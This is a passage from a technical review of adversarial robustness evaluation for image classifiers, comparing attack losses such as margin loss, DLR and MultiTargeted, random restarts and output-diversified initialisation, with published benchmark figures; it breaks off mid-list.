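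Apart from ties, the margin loss is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. It is negative on the image with probabilities (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) and positive on the image with probabilities (0.45, 0.55, 0.00). Its maximum over the allowed set is −m*(x), the negative of the minimum margin, so an attack that found this maximum would determine whether the image is robust.

If r is the wrong class with the highest logit at the current image, the gradient of the margin loss is ∇z_r − ∇z_y. It contains no exponentials, so neither term rounds to zero at a logit gap of 20 or 110. On very confident models, cross-entropy would often give the same signed step if the arithmetic were exact, because nearly all its weight would fall on r. Rounding therefore explains most of the 39-point difference on the Atzmon model.

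The margin loss still depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying the logits by ten multiplies the loss and its gradient by ten, which makes a raw gradient step ten times as long but leaves a signed step unchanged. Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask even this loss's gradient.

### The difference-of-logits ratio

To remove the dependence on scale, Croce and Hein proposed the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR). It divides the margin loss by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, written z_(1) and z_(3):

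DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

For logits (3, 2, 0) with the true class first, this gives −(3 − 2)/(3 − 0) = −1/3. For (30, 20, 0) it gives −10/30, which is again −1/3.

| Logits | Margin loss | DLR | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 0) | −1 | −1/3 | 0.349 |
| (30, 20, 0) | −10 | −1/3 | 0.000045 |
| (13, 12, 10) | −1 | −1/3 | 0.349 |

Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change any of the three losses, but only DLR also stays the same when every logit is multiplied by the same positive number. DLR lies between −1 and 0 on a correctly classified image and is positive only on a misclassified one. It needs at least three classes.

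DLR's denominator lets an attack raise the loss by pushing the third class down, without bringing the classifier any closer to an error. Changing the logits from (3, 2, 0) to (3, 2, −2), for example, raises DLR from −1/3 to −1/5 but leaves the margin at 1. This may be part of the reason why DLR did worse than the margin loss on the Atzmon model, where Auto-PGD with DLR gave an estimate of 44.50%. Croce and Hein, however, see the denominator as an advantage, because it favours images on which the true class and one rival are nearly level and well ahead of the rest.

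### How the three losses compare

Croce and Hein ran all three losses on the 43 models they used to compare step sizes. With momentum and a fixed step of ε/4, average robust accuracy was 54.84% for cross-entropy, 50.42% for the margin loss and 50.47% for DLR. With Auto-PGD, the averages were 54.00% for cross-entropy, 49.46% for the margin loss and 48.53% for DLR.

Cross-entropy is less weak on ordinary models than these averages suggest. About three quarters of the gap between it and the margin loss at the fixed step comes from three of the 43 models, on which cross-entropy failed badly. On most of the others, the two losses were within a couple of points of each other, and Gowal and colleagues also found that they performed about equally well on most models. The table shows five of the CIFAR-10 models. The first three columns of figures are attack estimates in per cent from PGD with momentum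 and a step of ε/4, and the last is the AutoAttack estimate.

| Model | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon | 61.79 | 60.69 | 60.82 | 59.53 |
| Madry | 44.81 | 45.77 | 46.30 | 44.04 |
| Pang (without adversarial training) | 85.72 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| Atzmon | 78.94 | 40.21 | 50.03 | 40.22 |
| Wang and Zhang (second model) | 69.06 | 65.76 | 48.62 | 26.93 |

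Cross-entropy is the best of the three losses on the Madry model but fails badly on the Pang model, which has almost no robustness. On the Wang and Zhang model, the margin loss is only slightly better than cross-entropy, and even DLR gives an estimate more than 20 points above AutoAttack's. When the best attack for each loss is used on each model, the margin loss is up to 21 points worse than DLR and at most 5 points better. DLR is therefore the safer choice if an evaluator can run only one of the two, although their averages are similar with a fixed step size. For models trained to resist ℓ2 perturbations, the choice among the three losses makes little difference.

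### When the leading rival is the wrong target

The margin loss considers only the wrong class that currently has the highest logit. That class may be unable to overtake the true class anywhere in the allowed set, while another wrong class with a lower logit could.

Gowal and colleagues illustrate this with a linear classifier that has one input value and three classes. Let δ be the change in the input, between −ε and ε, and let class 0 be the true class. With ε = 1, the following numbers produce the situation they describe:

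z₁ − z₀ = −0.5 + 0.4δ

z₂ − z₀ = −0.5 − 0.8δ

Class 1 gains on the true class as the input moves right but is still 0.1 behind at the right-hand end. Class 2 gains as the input moves left and is 0.3 ahead at the left-hand end. The left-hand end is therefore an adversarial example, which the model classifies as class 2.

The margin loss is the larger of the two differences. Its graph is a V with its minimum at δ = 0. Starting on the right, class 1 is the leading rival, and the gradient leads to δ = 1, where the classifier is still correct. Starting on the left, the gradient leads to δ = −1, where the attack succeeds. A random start has a 50% chance of falling on each side, so at least one of two random starts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5² = 75%.

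With a targeted loss, each restart targets one wrong class. The first maximises z₁ − z₀ and ends at δ = 1 without success. The second maximises z₂ − z₀, a straight line that rises to the left, so it reaches the adversarial example at δ = −1 from any starting point. The attack therefore succeeds 100% of the time with the same two restarts. Gowal and colleagues also draw a harder case in which the margin loss leads to the adversarial example from only about 13% of starting points, so two restarts succeed 25% of the time.

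They repeated the one-dimensional experiment a million times with random weights and biases. With three classes and two restarts, PGD on the margin loss found an adversarial example in 96.16% of the cases where one existed. It found one every time when both wrong classes could overtake the true class, but only 92.39% of the time when just one could. With more classes, the success rate was also lower when fewer of them could overtake the true class. Good classifiers tend to have few such classes, so this weakness matters most for the models that are hardest to attack.

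### Targeting every class in turn

The attack that cycles through the wrong classes is called MultiTargeted. At each restart it picks a class t ≠ y and maximises

L_t = z_t − z_y.

Any wrong label still counts as a success, even if it is not t, so the attack estimates the same robust accuracy as an untargeted attack. The method follows from exchanging two maxima:

max over x′ of max_{t≠y} (z_t − z_y) = max_{t≠y} of max over x′ of (z_t − z_y)

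The left-hand side is the highest margin loss in the allowed set. The right-hand side splits this search into C − 1 problems, one for each wrong class, and takes the largest result.

Gowal and colleagues prove that MultiTargeted, given at least C − 1 restarts, always finds an optimal perturbation for a linear model if the allowed set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. For a linear model, each z_t − z_y is a linear function of the input. Any local maximum of a linear function on a convex set is also a global maximum, so gradient ascent cannot stop at a lower one. The margin loss and cross-entropy are convex functions of a linear model's input, and a convex function can have several local maxima of different heights, as in the V-shaped example. The proof also covers a network that is exactly linear throughout the allowed set of one image, even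 if it is non-linear elsewhere.

The exchange of maxima is valid for every network, but the guarantee does not carry over to deep ones. In a deep network each z_t − z_y can have its own inferior local maxima, so a targeted run may get stuck at one, just as an untargeted run may. The paper explains this using the set of logit vectors that the allowed images produce. A linear map keeps that set convex, but a deep network can make it non-convex. The paper illustrates two nearly identical non-convex cases, one in which PGD on the margin loss is more likely to find the worst perturbation and one in which MultiTargeted is.

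The advantage of targeting should therefore depend on how close a network is to linear around the test images. To check this, Gowal and colleagues computed the gradients of the logits at a hundred random points around each of ten test images. On three robustly trained CIFAR-10 models, the gradients varied little in direction, as they would in a nearly linear network. The gradients of the public MNIST model by Madry and colleagues varied much more. In line with the theory, MultiTargeted did better than ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10 but slightly worse on that MNIST model with the same amount of computation. MultiTargeted again did better on a much smaller and more nearly linear MNIST network.

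Targeting every wrong class also takes more computation as the number of classes grows. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong classes, but ImageNet has 999, so the evaluator usually targets only the few with the highest logits. On four CIFAR-10 models, Gowal and colleagues compared MultiTargeted with a tuned PGD attack that used the same total number of steps. With only the top two wrong classes as targets, MultiTargeted was clearly stronger on all except the Madry model, and with more targets it was stronger on that one too. More restarts barely improved ordinary PGD.

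The choice of attack can also change how two models compare. On ImageNet at ε = 16/255, a network with extra denoising layers and a standard network trained by the same group had different robust accuracy under ordinary PGD but were level under MultiTargeted.

Croce and Hein made a similar comparison with a targeted version of DLR:

Targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2)

The targeted loss needs a different denominator because the original one would equal z_y − z_t whenever the true class had the largest logit and the target had the third-largest. The loss would then be constant at −1, so its gradient would be zero. Replacing the third-largest logit in the denominator with the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits avoids this. For logits (3, 2, 0, −2), with the first class as the true class and the third as the target, the new loss is −3/4.

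They ran Auto-PGD on the untargeted loss with five restarts and on the targeted loss with nine target classes. The table gives the resulting estimates for some of the models, in per cent.

| Dataset and model | Untargeted DLR | Targeted DLR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Carmon | 60.64 | 59.54 | −1.10 |
| CIFAR-10, Madry | 46.03 | 44.28 | −1.75 |
| CIFAR-10, Ding | 50.26 | 41.74 | −8.52 |
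| CIFAR-10, Kim and Wang | 48.41 | 35.93 | −12.48 |
| CIFAR-100, Hendrycks | 31.66 | 28.48 | −3.18 |
| ImageNet, Engstrom | 32.0 | 27.7 | −4.3 |
| MNIST, Madry | 89.75 | 90.57 | +0.82 |
| MNIST, Jang | 92.15 | 93.56 | +1.41 |

The targeted attack gave the lower estimate in 35 of 36 cases on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For the 24 CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255, the median reduction was 2.75 points. It did worse on six of nine MNIST models, which fits Gowal and colleagues' finding that the MNIST network by Madry and colleagues is far from linear. The targeted attack used nine runs and the other attack used five, so extra computation may explain some of the improvement. It is unlikely to explain all of it, since Gowal and colleagues found an advantage with equal computation.

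The targeted DLR attack also had the smallest worst-case gap of the four attacks in AutoAttack. Its estimate was always less than 12 points above the best attack's estimate on the same model, whereas the estimate from Auto-PGD with cross-entropy was up to 89 points above.

### Alternating losses within a run

An evaluator can also combine losses without adding runs. In *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022) start PGD with one loss, then switch to another halfway through and continue from the current image. They tested this on 25 robust models, taking 100 signed steps of ε/4 from the unaltered image with no restarts. The combined attack therefore used as many steps as each single-loss attack, and the comparison involved no randomness.

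Starting with cross-entropy and finishing with the margin loss or DLR gave a lower estimate of robust accuracy than either of the two losses alone on all 25 models. The average reductions below are in percentage points, relative to the better of the two losses alone.

| Dataset | Cross-entropy, then margin loss | Cross-entropy, then DLR |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (15 models) | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| CIFAR-100 (6 models) | 0.81 | 1.19 |
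| ImageNet (4 models) | 2.08 | 2.29 |

Switching from the margin loss to DLR gave estimates within 0.06 points of those from the better loss alone, presumably because the two formulas are so similar. Running all three losses in succession was only slightly better on average than running two, and on some models it was worse. Antoniou and colleagues suggest that dividing 100 steps among three losses leaves too few steps to make full use of each.

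They explain the gain by arguing that changing the loss takes the search to more distant images. They illustrate this with a linear classifier that has two inputs and three classes, where the margin loss gets stuck and cross-entropy succeeds. Their stated radius of 0.4 cannot be right for the weights they give, because the nearest adversarial example is about 0.5 away, but the illustration works at a radius of 0.6. At the starting point, class 2 is slightly ahead of class 3, so the margin loss compares the true class only with class 2, which cannot overtake it within the radius. Cross-entropy gives classes 2 and 3 almost equal weight. Class 3's logit responds more strongly to the input, so the attack moves towards class 3 and finds an adversarial example on the second step.

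With all three losses, the alternating attack also gave lower estimates of robust accuracy on all 15 CIFAR-10 models than untargeted versions of AutoAttack's three gradient-based attacks. Its estimates were on average 0.42 points below those of the best of the three, even though it used a fixed step size and no momentum. *MOS-Attack* (2025) extends this approach by combining up to eight losses in a single attack.

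### Rescaled cross-entropy and the probability margin

When the logits are divided by a fixed number, as in the experiment on the Atzmon model, the evaluator must choose that number. In 2023 Yu and Xu proposed a loss, MIFPE, that sets the divisor automatically. At each step it divides the logits by the current gap between the two largest and then applies cross-entropy. The attack treats this gap as a constant when it computes the gradient. After the division the two largest logits always differ by 1, so a large gap cannot make the probabilities underflow.

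*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed gap of 1 with a value recomputed at every step to minimise a bound on the relative rounding error. With 100 steps of PGD on the Atzmon model, plain cross-entropy gave a robust accuracy estimate of 79.12% and the new loss, T-MIFPE, gave 40.12%. The refinement adds little to the original MIFPE, which it never improved on by more than 0.2 points across 15 CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞.

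Results from Yu and colleagues suggest that rounding is only part of the reason why attacks with cross-entropy overestimate robustness, although they regard it as the fundamental one. T-MIFPE gave a lower estimate than the margin loss on 14 of the 15 models, by 0.42 to 2.24 points, even though the margin loss contains no exponentials and so avoids this rounding problem. Rescaling also changes how much weight each rival class gets. Far from the decision boundary, it shrinks the logits and spreads the weight over several classes. Once the gap falls below 1, it enlarges the logits and concentrates the weight on the leading rival. The attack may therefore benefit from a gradual change of focus, as an alternating attack does. T-MIFPE can still overestimate robustness considerably. On a CIFAR-10 model trained with a method called MMA, it gave 47.05%, against 39.76% for AutoAttack.

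The probability-margin loss of Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, takes the margin between probabilities instead of logits. With r again the leading wrong class,

L_pm = p_r − p_y.

For the cat picture it is 0.287 − 0.706, or about −0.42. Like the ordinary margin loss, it is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong, but it always lies between −1 and 1. The two are closely related. The ordinary margin loss equals log p_r − log p_y, which is the sum of a targeted cross-entropy term, log p_r, and ordinary cross-entropy, −log p_y. The gradient of the probability margin combines the same two terms with different weights:

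∇L_pm = p_y ∇(−log p_y) + p_r ∇(log p_r)

When the classifier is confident and correct, p_y is much larger than p_r, and the attack mostly follows cross-entropy. At the decision boundary the two weights are equal, and the attack follows the ordinary margin loss.

Xie and colleagues tested the loss on 29 of the highest-ranked models on RobustBench. In plain PGD with 100 steps, it gave a lower estimate of robust accuracy than cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR on all 29. On average, its estimate was lower than the best of these three by about a quarter of a percentage point on CIFAR-10, a little more on CIFAR-100 and about 1.3 points on ImageNet.

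The probability margin does less well against newer losses. In the same study, plain PGD gave a lower estimate of robust accuracy with MIFPE than with the probability margin on 28 of the 29 models, by 0.30 to 0.77 points. Alternating between losses also gave a lower estimate than the probability margin on 28 models, and the exception was the same ImageNet model in both comparisons.

The probability margin did best as part of the probability-margin attack (PMA). PMA maximises only one of the two terms, p_r or −p_y, for the first 25 of its 100 steps, then maximises the full difference. Within each stage, the step size falls smoothly from 2ε to zero. Ma and colleagues had designed this two-stage procedure for the ordinary margin loss, because one term's gradient can be so large that the other's has little effect. PMA gave the lowest estimate of any single attack in the study on all 29 models,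 though its lead over the runner-up was less than a quarter of a point. Replacing the ordinary margin loss with the probability margin in the same procedure lowered the estimate by between 0.01 and 0.55 points.

These models all have at least moderate robustness, so the results give little indication of how the loss performs on a model like Atzmon's. Every term in the loss's gradient contains the probability of a wrong class as a factor, and at a gap of 110 all of those probabilities underflow to zero, as they do with cross-entropy.

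## Random restarts and output-diversified starting points

On a classifier with no random components, PGD always follows the same path from the same starting point, so each restart begins at a new random point in the allowed set. The evaluator counts an image as broken if any run finds an adversarial example for it. Suppose a classifier labels ten unaltered images correctly, one run breaks images 1 and 2, and another breaks images 2 and 3. Either run alone would give a robust accuracy estimate of 80%, but together they give 70%. Extra restarts can only lower the estimate or leave it unchanged.

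### Restarts as repeated draws

Let pᵢ be the probability that one run from a random starting point finds an adversarial example for image i. A robust image has pᵢ = 0, and an image that the classifier already gets wrong counts as pᵢ = 1. The starting points are independent of one another, so R runs all fail with probability (1 − pᵢ)^R. Averaging over the n test images gives the expected attack estimate after R runs:

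expected estimate = (1/n) · Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^R

As R grows, every term with a positive pᵢ shrinks towards zero, leaving only the terms for the robust images. How quickly this happens depends on the vulnerable images with the smallest pᵢ.

In a hypothetical test set of 100 images, 50 are robust, 40 are easy to break (pᵢ = 0.9) and 10 are hard to break (pᵢ = 0.002), so the true robust accuracy is 50%.

| Runs | Easy images still unbroken | Hard images still unbroken | Expected estimate |
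|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 9.98 | 64.0% |
| 10 | 0.00 | 9.80 | 59.8% |
| 20 | 0.00 | 9.61 | 59.6% |
| 100 | 0.00 | 8.19 | 58.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 1.35 | 51.4% |

The estimate drops quickly as the attack succeeds on the easy images, then almost stops moving. There is an 82% chance that it does not change at all between the tenth and twentieth runs. An evaluator who plotted the first 20 runs would see the curve level off just below 60% and might conclude that the attack had converged, even though the estimate was still almost ten percentage points too high.

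Repeated failures on one image are also weak evidence that it is robust. If R runs have failed, the evaluator can rule out, with 95% confidence, only values of pᵢ above roughly 3/R. Twenty failures are compatible with a pᵢ of up to 14%, and 1,000 failures with a pᵢ of up to 0.3%. The vision transformer benchmark in the 2026 verification competition consists of images that survived 1,000 restarts, so more PGD runs could still find adversarial examples for some of them. An evaluator needs about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance of breaking one of the hard images in the example.

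The success rate of a single run can also be misleading. In the example, the first run breaks on average 36 of the 50 vulnerable images, or 72%. If every vulnerable image had pᵢ = 0.72, ten runs would bring the estimate to within a thousandth of a percentage point of 50%. The estimate after ten runs is instead 59.8% because pᵢ varies so much between the vulnerable images.

Most of the computation goes to images that the attack cannot break. The evaluator can drop an image as soon as one run breaks it, but must keep attacking the rest. In the example, a budget of 1,000 restarts takes about 54,400 runs on average, and 50,000 of those attack robust images. The evaluator cannot tell these images from the ten hard ones in advance.

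The probability pᵢ depends on the attack as well as on the image and the model. In Gowal and colleagues' V-shaped example, the margin loss has pᵢ = 0.5, whereas a loss aimed at the right target class has pᵢ = 1. Improving the attack can help far more than repeating it. If pᵢ rose from 0.002 to 0.2 on the hard images, ten runs would be slightly more likely to find an adversarial example than 1,000 runs are now. If masked gradients make pᵢ practically zero on a vulnerable image, no feasible number of restarts will reveal the vulnerability.

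### Which adversarial examples PGD misses

Tjeng and colleagues interpret pᵢ geometrically. A run succeeds exactly when it starts in the basin of attraction of an adversarial example, which is the set of points from which the gradient steps lead to that example. If the starting points are uniform over the allowed set, pᵢ is the fraction of that set that these basins cover.

They expected this share to depend on the size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error. If a tiny change is enough, adversarial examples probably fill much of the allowed set, and many paths lead to them. If the smallest such change is almost as large as ε, adversarial examples may occupy only a small region near the edge of the set.

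They could check this because their complete verifier finds the smallest damaging perturbation of each image. For each of four MNIST networks with the same architecture and training method but different training radii, they used only the test images that had an adversarial example within the network's training radius. They sorted these images into bins of width 0.01 by the size of the smallest damaging perturbation, ran PGD once on each image from a random start, and recorded the share of images in each bin that it successfully attacked.

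PGD succeeded on nearly all the images whose smallest damaging perturbation was small. On all four networks, its success rate dropped sharply as that perturbation approached ε. For a given size of smallest perturbation, PGD also succeeded more often on the network trained for the smaller radius, as long as the perturbation was well below both training radii.

One run per image gives only the average pᵢ in each bin, a coarse measure, as Tjeng and colleagues acknowledge. With a success rate of 60%, every image in the bin might have pᵢ = 0.6, in which case ten restarts would break almost all of them. Or 60% of the images might have a pᵢ near 1 and the rest a pᵢ near 0, in which case ten restarts would break few more images than a single run would.

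The images that PGD misses tend to be those that only just fail to be robust. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this by training a network to have as many adversarial examples as possible just inside ε, so that it looks robust under PGD but isn't. Ordinary robust training may have a milder effect of the same kind, since it tends to make the smallest damaging perturbation larger.

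### Restarts against steps

The compute needed to attack one image is roughly proportional to the number of steps multiplied by the number of restarts, so an evaluator with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between longer runs and more runs. With a fixed step size, stopping a run as soon as it loops, as Doldo and colleagues did, frees some of that compute for restarts.

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, give figures for both options on a CIFAR-10 model at ε = 8/255. Increasing the number of steps from 20 to 100, without restarts, lowered the estimated robust accuracy from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluation by Marius Mosbach with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts gave 52.9%. At first sight, the extra steps lowered the estimate by 0.2 points and the restarts lowered it by another 4.3.

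The 52.9% comes from a subset of 1,000 test images and the other figures from the full set of 10,000, which weakens the comparison. The standard error of the 52.9% estimate is about 1.6 points, so chance alone would seldom produce a gap of 4.3 points, but it could account for a point or two. Yamamura and colleagues tested the effect of a few restarts on the full test set, using what appears to be the same model. Auto-PGD with the margin loss gave an estimate of 56.47% after one run and 56.18% after five. Their five-run estimate is still more than three points above Mosbach's estimate from a thousand runs, and the published figures are not enough to separate the effect of the restarts from that of the images.

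*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) gives a cleaner comparison because it uses the same 1,000 images throughout each test. It examines three ways of training a network with a penalty on its logits. Logit squeezing penalises large logits, clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of different unaltered images, and adversarial logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of an image and an adversarial version of it. The table gives the attacks' estimates of robust accuracy in per cent. The attack in the second column of figures uses more and larger steps, and the attack in the third adds restarts.

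| Dataset and training | Default steps, one run | Better steps, one run | Better steps, many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 |
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4 | 29.1 | 4.1 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| MNIST, adversarial training and pairing | 96.6 | 93.8 | 85.7 |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0 | 7.6 | 6.7 |

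On MNIST, at ε = 0.3, the default attack used 40 steps of size 0.01. The better setting was 200 steps of about 0.2, and the last column shows results from 10,000 runs. For the logit-squeezed network, the better step setting lowered estimated robust accuracy by 31.6 points, and restarts lowered it by another 34.0. Neither change alone would have shown that the network had almost no robustness. Restarts also had the larger effect on the adversarially trained network, accounting for 4.7 of the 7.2 points by which its estimate fell.

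On CIFAR-10, taking more and larger steps lowered the estimate of robust accuracy more than restarts did. The default attack took ten steps of 2/255, which can move a pixel by at most 20/255, but the radius was 16/255, so crossing the whole interval takes 32/255. With 400 steps of 4/255, the estimate for the logit-squeezed network fell by 20 points, and using 100 runs lowered it by another 5.3. Part of the difference between the datasets may reflect the number of runs, since MNIST had a hundred times as many.

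Restarts can also reverse a ranking. On MNIST, after a single attack run with better steps, estimated robust accuracy was 1.1 points higher when logit pairing was added to adversarial training. After 10,000 runs, the network with pairing was 2.3 points behind. With 1,000 images, neither gap is large enough to be certain, but the initial 1.1-point lead does not support the claim that pairing helped.

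Mosbach and colleagues attribute the need for so many restarts to a distorted loss surface with many local maxima. For several MNIST images, they recorded the cross-entropy that PGD reached on the network with clean logit pairing in each of 10,000 runs. They used a threshold of −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. Above this value, the true class has a probability below 0.1, so the other nine classes share more than 0.9 and at least one of them must be more probable than the true class. For some images, only a few starting points led to a loss above the threshold, as with the ten hard images in the example.

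*Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) proposes label smoothing and logit squeezing as a replacement for adversarial training, and reports that the accuracy of one logit-squeezed CIFAR-10 model levels off at nine random restarts. Nine failed restarts on an image are still compatible with a pᵢ of up to 28%, so the plateau is weak evidence that the remaining images are robust. *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) later attacked several logit-regularised networks with Auto-PGD, using five restarts with cross-entropy and five with the targeted DLR loss, and concluded that these methods are not robust enough against strong attacks unless training also includes adversarial examples.

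For most adversarially trained models, a few uniform restarts barely change the estimated robust accuracy. In Yamamura and colleagues' results for 42 CIFAR-10 models, increasing Auto-PGD from one run to five lowered the estimate by a median of 0.2 points. The largest reduction was on a model by Ding and colleagues, from 51.27% to 50.33%. Five runs of the conjugate gradient attack brought the same model down to 44.23%, even though the small change across Auto-PGD restarts would suggest convergence. The five Auto-PGD runs started from different points but mostly failed on the same images.

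### Why uniform starting points are so alike

Two random points in the allowed set differ in almost every pixel, yet the classifier gives them nearly the same logits. Over a small set, a logit changes by roughly the sum of gⱼdⱼ, the products of its gradient entries and the pixel changes. At a uniform random start, each dⱼ is equally likely to be positive or negative, so most of the terms cancel. The sum has a standard deviation of

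(ε/√3) · √(Σⱼ gⱼ²),

whereas a signed step of size ε along the gradient changes the logit by ε · Σⱼ |gⱼ|. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If all the gradient entries had the same size, the random change would typically be 1/√(3 · 3,072), or 1/96, of the change from the signed step. Real gradients are uneven, which makes the ratio less extreme, but a random start still explores little of the range of outputs that the allowed set contains.

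PGD mostly moves the input toward the wrong class with the highest score. If that class is the same at every starting point, every run is likely to move toward it.

### Output-diversified initialisation

Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, proposed choosing starting points that differ in their logits. Their method is called output-diversified initialisation (ODI). Write f(x) for the list of C logits and w for a list of C random weights. ODI moves the image so as to increase

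w · f(x) = w₁z₁(x) + … + w_C z_C(x).

The step pushes a class's logit up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative. Under an ℓ∞ threat model, one restart works as follows.

1. Draw a point x uniformly from the allowed set.
2. Draw each of the C weights in w uniformly from the interval between −1 and 1.
3. Compute the gradient of w · f(x) with respect to the pixel values.
4. Take a signed step of size ε along this gradient and project the result back onto the allowed set.
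5. Repeat lines 3 and 4 once with the same w.
6. Run PGD from the resulting image with its usual surrogate loss.

The next restart begins at line 1 with a new w. ODI does not use the true label, which is needed only once PGD starts. The original formula also divides the gradient by its length, but this does not change the sign. Under ℓ2, the method uses the normalised gradient instead of its sign.

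For a picture of a cat with the classes "cat", "dog" and "ship", one restart might draw w = (−0.5, 0.2, 0.9). The two ODI steps then raise the "ship" logit strongly, raise the "dog" logit slightly and lower the "cat" logit. PGD may therefore start from a point where "ship" has the highest logit of the wrong classes, even though "dog" had a higher logit than "ship" on the original image. Another restart might draw w = (0.8, −0.3, 0.1), which increases the classifier's confidence in the correct class before PGD begins.

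Two steps of size ε can move a pixel value from one end of its interval to the other, so ODI usually finishes at or near a corner of the allowed set. Tashiro and colleagues tried ten combinations of step size and number of ODI steps on a CIFAR-10 model, all with enough total movement to cross the interval. The average estimates of robust accuracy ranged only from 44.42% to 44.47%. They therefore kept to two steps, each of which takes about as much computation as a step of PGD.

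To measure how diverse the starting points were, they drew ten for each of 100 CIFAR-10 images and computed the average distance between the logit vectors that an adversarially trained network produced for them. The distance was 0.38 for uniform starts and 6.41 for ODI. Two steps of ordinary PGD from uniform starts gave only 0.43, so ODI's diversity comes from its random directions, not its extra steps.

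### What ODI gains for the same computation

Tashiro and colleagues then compared ODI with uniform starts. Both attacks used the margin loss, the same step size and 20 restarts. To keep the computation equal, they ran one fewer PGD step for each step of ODI. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 models were Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained networks, and the ImageNet model was a network with denoising layers. The table gives each attack's estimate of robust accuracy in per cent, averaged over three trials.

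| Dataset | ε | Steps per run, including ODI | Uniform starts | ODI starts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 40 | 90.31 | 90.21 | −0.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 20 | 46.06 | 44.45 | −1.61 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 50 | 43.5 | 42.3 | −1.2 |

The CIFAR-10 attack took at most 400 steps per image. Gowal and colleagues' tuned PGD attack, which used uniform starts, needed up to 180,000 steps to reduce the same model's accuracy to 44.51%. For this model, better starting points helped the attack more than a 450-fold increase in computation.

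ODI also helps attacks other than PGD. Tashiro and colleagues added it to Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, not for one within a fixed radius. Over ten restarts, the average perturbation size fell from 0.71 to 0.67 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.58 to 1.32 on ImageNet, but only from 2.27 to 2.25 on MNIST.

ODI also exposed larger errors in published evaluations. On six defended CIFAR-10 models, using 20 uniform starts instead of one lowered the estimate by 0.4 to 3.2 points. Replacing those 20 with ODI starts lowered it by a further 0.8 to 17.0 points. The largest drop was from 56.49% to 39.52%, on a model that ranked third of the six after a single run and last after ODI. The model that ranked first after a single run, with 62.63%, fell to second with 57.43% after ODI.

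### Where ODI helps little

ODI can do worse than a uniform start if the evaluator runs the attack only once. Tashiro and colleagues observed this in some of their tests and attributed it to the randomness of w, since a direction that favours the true class, or a wrong class that the attack is unlikely to reach, can lead to a poor local maximum. With more restarts, at least one direction is likely to be useful.

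The restart model shows how this can happen. Suppose that in the example of 100 images, ODI lowered pᵢ from 0.9 to 0.7 on the easy images but raised it from 0.002 to 0.05 on the hard ones.

| Runs | Uniform starts | ODI starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.0% | 71.5% |
| 2 | 60.4% | 62.6% |
| 5 | 59.9% | 57.8% |
| 20 | 59.6% | 53.6% |
| 100 | 58.2% | 50.1% |

These numbers are invented, but they show why comparing attacks on a single run can favour the one that is weaker over many runs. An evaluator who can run the attack only once has a good reason to start from the unaltered image or a uniform random point.

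MNIST is the other weak case. Tashiro and colleagues suggest that the MNIST model is closer to linear than the other two, so that variety in the pixels translates more directly into variety in the logits. However, Gowal and colleagues measured gradients and found that, around a test image, Madry and colleagues' public MNIST model was less linear than the CIFAR-10 models.

Another explanation fits both sets of results. On a nearly linear network, PGD fails mainly because it moves toward the wrong rival class, and ODI helps by changing which rival has the highest score at the start. Auto-PGD, at least, rarely switches rivals after that. Yamamura and colleagues found that with the margin loss it did so on only 1.36% of CIFAR-10 images. On this explanation, a new rival helps less on the MNIST model because the loss surface for each rival has poor local maxima. That would also explain MultiTargeted's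 weaker results on MNIST.

The step size may also contribute. At ε = 0.3, two steps of size ε jump across a large set, which Tashiro and colleagues considered unsuitable for finding varied starting points on MNIST. Their tuned attack instead took 50 steps of 0.05 and used many more restarts, and it reached 88.13%.

### Learning the direction from earlier successes

ODI draws w from the same distribution for every model. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, tested whether some directions work better than others on a given model. They attacked 11 defended models with ODI, using 50 restarts, and recorded w for every successful attack. If the direction made no difference, the weights in these successful draws would still average about zero, but they did not on any of the 11 models.

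On some models, the successful directions had a negative average weight for the true class and a positive one for the class the classifier ended up choosing. An attacker would expect this, but it is also partly a result of the counting method, because the class eventually chosen depends on which class w pushed up. The results on the other models are harder to explain. On some, the average weight was positive for both classes. On others, it was positive for the true class and negative for the class eventually chosen, so the attack did better when it first moved away from the error it later found. Liu and colleagues suggest gradient masking as a possible reason.

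Their adaptive method starts with one restart of ordinary ODI and collects the directions that led to adversarial examples. For each class it adds up that class's weights in these directions and keeps only the sign of the total. Later restarts build w in three parts:

- For the true class, the weight comes from the interval between −0.5 and 0.1 if the sign is negative, and between −0.1 and 0.5 if it is positive.
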